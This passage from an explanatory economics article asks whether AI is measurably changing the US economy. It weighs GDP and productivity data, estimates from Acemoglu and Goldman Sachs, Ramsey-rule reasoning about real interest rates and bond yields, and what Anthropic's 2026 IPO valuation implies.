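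Imports cancel part of the effect. GDP measures what a country produces, so it subtracts what the country buys from abroad. If US companies spend $300 billion more on data centers than they did the year before, and 60% of that goes to imported equipment, imports rise by $180 billion and GDP rises by only $120 billion, or about 0.4% of a $32 trillion economy. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that chip imports reduced growth in the third quarter and that the demand for data centers squeezed out home building. The loss of home building is another reason not to credit AI with the whole increase in investment.

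PIMCO estimated that AI-related activity added about half a percentage point to US growth in the first half of 2025. It thought this activity could have added about a full point if companies hadn't imported so much of the equipment.

The boost also depends on spending continuing to rise. In the example, if companies spend the same amount the next year, data centers add nothing to growth. If companies cut spending by $300 billion, data centers subtract 0.4 percentage points from growth, even though the country has more AI capacity than ever.

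Productivity is somewhat less sensitive than output to the construction boom, because building a data center adds hours of work as well as output. That makes it a better test of whether AI is useful, particularly in industries that use AI without building it. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year, so it shows no sign of a benefit from AI so far.

### How much growth should AI cause?

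Economists disagree widely about how large an effect to look for. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it) by at most 0.66% over ten years. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread use of AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which comes to about 16% over ten years.

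Acemoglu's estimate multiplies four numbers. The last column of the table uses invented inputs to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Step | Acemoglu | More optimistic inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy's work that AI could affect | 20% | 50% |
| Part of that worth handing to AI within ten years | 23% | 80% |
| Saving in labor costs on those tasks | 27% | 50% |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | 53.5% |
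| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 10.7% |

Each optimistic input is at most four times Acemoglu's, but together they raise the result sixteenfold. Briggs and Kodnani likewise assumed that AI could take over around a quarter of current work, compared with less than 5% in Acemoglu's calculation. They also assumed that most workers who lost their jobs would find other productive work.

Acemoglu's inputs now look too low for the best AI systems. The 23% comes from a study of when it would pay to automate visual tasks, and the 27% comes from trials of early AI assistants. Neither covered agents that can finish a day's programming work. But companies still have to find enough tasks that AI can do reliably, and businesses outside software have been slower to adopt it.

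Acemoglu's formula works for small changes to existing tasks and excludes AI that speeds up science or improves itself. It therefore estimates ordinary gains and isn't evidence against a transformation through automated research. By contrast, Epoch AI's GATE model produces huge estimates because it assumes that enough computing can eventually automate every task.

Even an effect as large as an industrial revolution could take a long time to appear. Ye and colleagues assume that AI with an effect that large would raise growth in output per person to 4.1% a year by 2100, compared with about 2.1% if AI resembles earlier information technology. Two years of data could not distinguish those paths. Acemoglu estimates an effect of less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which would never be visible among the normal ups and downs of productivity.

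### Why the statistics may be late

People may still use AI for too little of their work to affect national totals. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that people used generative AI in 5.7% of US working hours in mid-2025. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, total productivity would rise by about 1.4%, or less than half a percentage point a year over three years. Use has probably grown a good deal since then.

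Reorganizing a business can also reduce measured productivity at first. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units of output, and the company assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output drops to 90 units with the same number of employees. The redesign may later raise output to 130 units, but until then the statistics show only the drop in output.

Official accounts don't have a category for AI, which makes its spread hard to follow. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Software Eating the World?* that companies increasingly rent AI through cloud services. When a bank buys servers, the accounts record an investment by the bank, but when it rents the same computing, they record an operating expense and list the servers under the cloud company. A study of AI's effects in banking would therefore undercount the AI that banks use. Price statistics also tend to miss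 improvements in quality, such as when a subscription costs the same but comes with a much better model.

Measurement problems like these are more likely to hide the source of gains than the gains themselves. If statisticians underestimate how much AI has improved, a law firm that uses it will seem to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity will rise. Nordhaus looked for such unexplained gains in industries that used computers and didn't find them. A transformation would eventually have to appear in the productivity of firms that use AI, unless consumers received most of the benefit directly, for instance through free chatbots.

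Detailed employment data may show an effect earlier than national totals. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks payroll records at 25,000 firms. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has shrunk 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. These young workers made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, so a real effect on them could easily go unnoticed in total employment. The cause is disputed. One study that the lab cites found that the decline in hiring of junior staff could be due to remote work, and a Danish study found that the decline was unrelated to whether firms encouraged the use of AI.

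The lags weaken the evidence against a transformation without making it evidence for one. Productivity growth in 2026 would probably be normal whether AI is an ordinary technology or automated research is two years away from transforming the economy.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices depend on expectations, so they could change before the economy does. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2025), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction.

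The reasoning starts with someone who can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. An extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. A standard way to express this is that its value is proportional to consumption^(−θ). If θ is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of another dollar. People are also impatient, so they discount next year by a rate ρ, and there is a chance d that they won't be alive to spend the money. If their consumption grows at a rate g, spending and lending are equally attractive when

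(1 − d) × (1 + r) ÷ ((1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ) = 1

For small numbers, this is approximately

r = ρ + θ × g + d

Without the last term, economists call this the Ramsey rule. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, it gives these rates:

| Expected future | Real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2% growth | 3% |
| 10% growth | 11% |
| 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction | 8% |

People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to get them to lend.

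Long-term bonds are the natural place to look, because their yields reflect expected rates over decades. Suppose growth is certain to stay at 2% for ten years and then might jump to 10% for good. Under the same assumptions, the real yield on a thirty-year bond depends on the probability of the jump:

| Probability that growth jumps in ten years | Thirty-year real yield |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
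| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20% chance of a transformation raises the yield by only 0.6 points. Even if growth after the jump were far faster, or the jump meant extinction, that chance could add no more than about 0.75 points. Bonds would still pay off as usual in the other 80% of cases, which account for most of their value. The yield on a ten-year bond wouldn't change at all. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of a transformation soon, but investors could still see a sizable minority chance of one.

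Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the theory with data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys in many countries, which show higher long-term real rates where people expect faster growth. The link could be weaker for AI if people expect the gains to go mostly to a few owners of AI companies. Everyone else would then have no reason to save less, and workers who fear for their jobs might save more.

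### What bond yields have done

Yields on the US Treasury's inflation-protected bonds directly measure real yields. At the end of 2025, they were a little under 2% for ten-year bonds and about 2.6% for thirty-year bonds. In July 2026, the Stanford tracker classed ten-year real yields as mild evidence of transformation because they were elevated but still within their historical range.

The ten-year yield was already about 1.5% when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation. It was above 4% in early 2000, and no growth explosion followed. Between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, the thirty-year yield rose by about a point, more than the ten-year yield did. This matches the pattern in the table that would be expected if investors had started to take a distant transformation seriously, but heavy government borrowing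 would produce it too. Borrowing to build data centers also pushes rates up, even if growth stays ordinary.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news by comparing US bond yields before and after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If investors saw each release as a step toward explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. The fall was largest for long-term bonds and appeared in ordinary Treasury, inflation-protected and corporate bonds.

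Under the Ramsey rule, the result means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty about growth didn't explain the result.

Investors may still have thought AI was useful. Yields respond to how a model compares with what investors expected, so even an impressive model can disappoint. In the example above, if a release lowered the probability of a transformation from 20% to 15%, the thirty-year yield would fall by about 0.15 points. Investors could also have bought bonds because they feared for their wages.

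The result could also be a coincidence. Those two years had few major releases, and bond yields were moving a great deal in response to inflation and the Federal Reserve. The longer the period after a release, the more unrelated news it includes. The study is reasonable evidence that investors didn't treat the models of 2023 and 2024 as signs of an approaching transformation, but it can't show how they interpret the agents of 2026.

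### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. They closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, although it had just reported a quarterly operating loss.

Anthropic would need large profits to justify a price of $1.5 trillion, but it would not need to transform the economy. Investors often pay about 25 times yearly earnings for a successful technology company, which at this price means $60 billion of profit a year. Meta earned about $62 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and Microsoft earned about $100 billion in its 2025 financial year. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need $240 billion of yearly revenue, three times its run rate in October.

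If the profits took five years to arrive and investors required a 10% annual return in the meantime, Anthropic would have to be worth $2.4 trillion by then. At the same multiple, that would require about $97 billion of profit. That is a demanding target for a company with strong competitors, but several ordinary technology companies have reached it.

Investors with very different forecasts could agree on a company's price. One might be sure that Anthropic will become a company like Microsoft and value it at $1.5 trillion. Another might see a 10% chance that it automates research and becomes worth $10 trillion, and a 90% chance that it is worth about $560 billion. The second investor's probability-weighted average is also about $1.5 trillion.

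For the stock market as a whole, a transformation could even lower prices relative to profits, because it would raise interest rates. If companies pay out all their profits, and these grow as fast as the economy, then

price ÷ yearly profit = 1 ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose the required return is the Ramsey rate plus 3 points for risk. With θ at 1, shares are worth 25 times profits whether the economy grows 2% or 10% a year, because the required return rises exactly as much as growth does. With θ at 2, the multiple drops from about 17 at 2% growth to about 7 at 10%. A company like Anthropic could still gain if its profits grew much faster than the economy, but innovators have historically kept only a small share of the value they create.

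Companies' investment plans give another indirect forecast. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that productivity within the AI sector would have to rise 2.7-fold to justify the capex that the biggest technology companies have planned through 2027. If that sector made up 3% of the economy, the boom would add perhaps 3% to 5% to total output, which would be a great success for the sector but far from a transformation of the economy. The calculation assumes that the companies are investing the right amount, which their shareholders are unsure about.

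Stan reports that worries about AI pushed major US stock indexes to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. A shortage of shares could raise Anthropic's price even if investors' expectations of AI stayed the same. A rise of several percentage points in long-term real yields, alongside rising AI shares and without a surge in government borrowing, would be much better evidence that investors expect a transformation, because ordinary profits can explain expensive shares but not yields that high.
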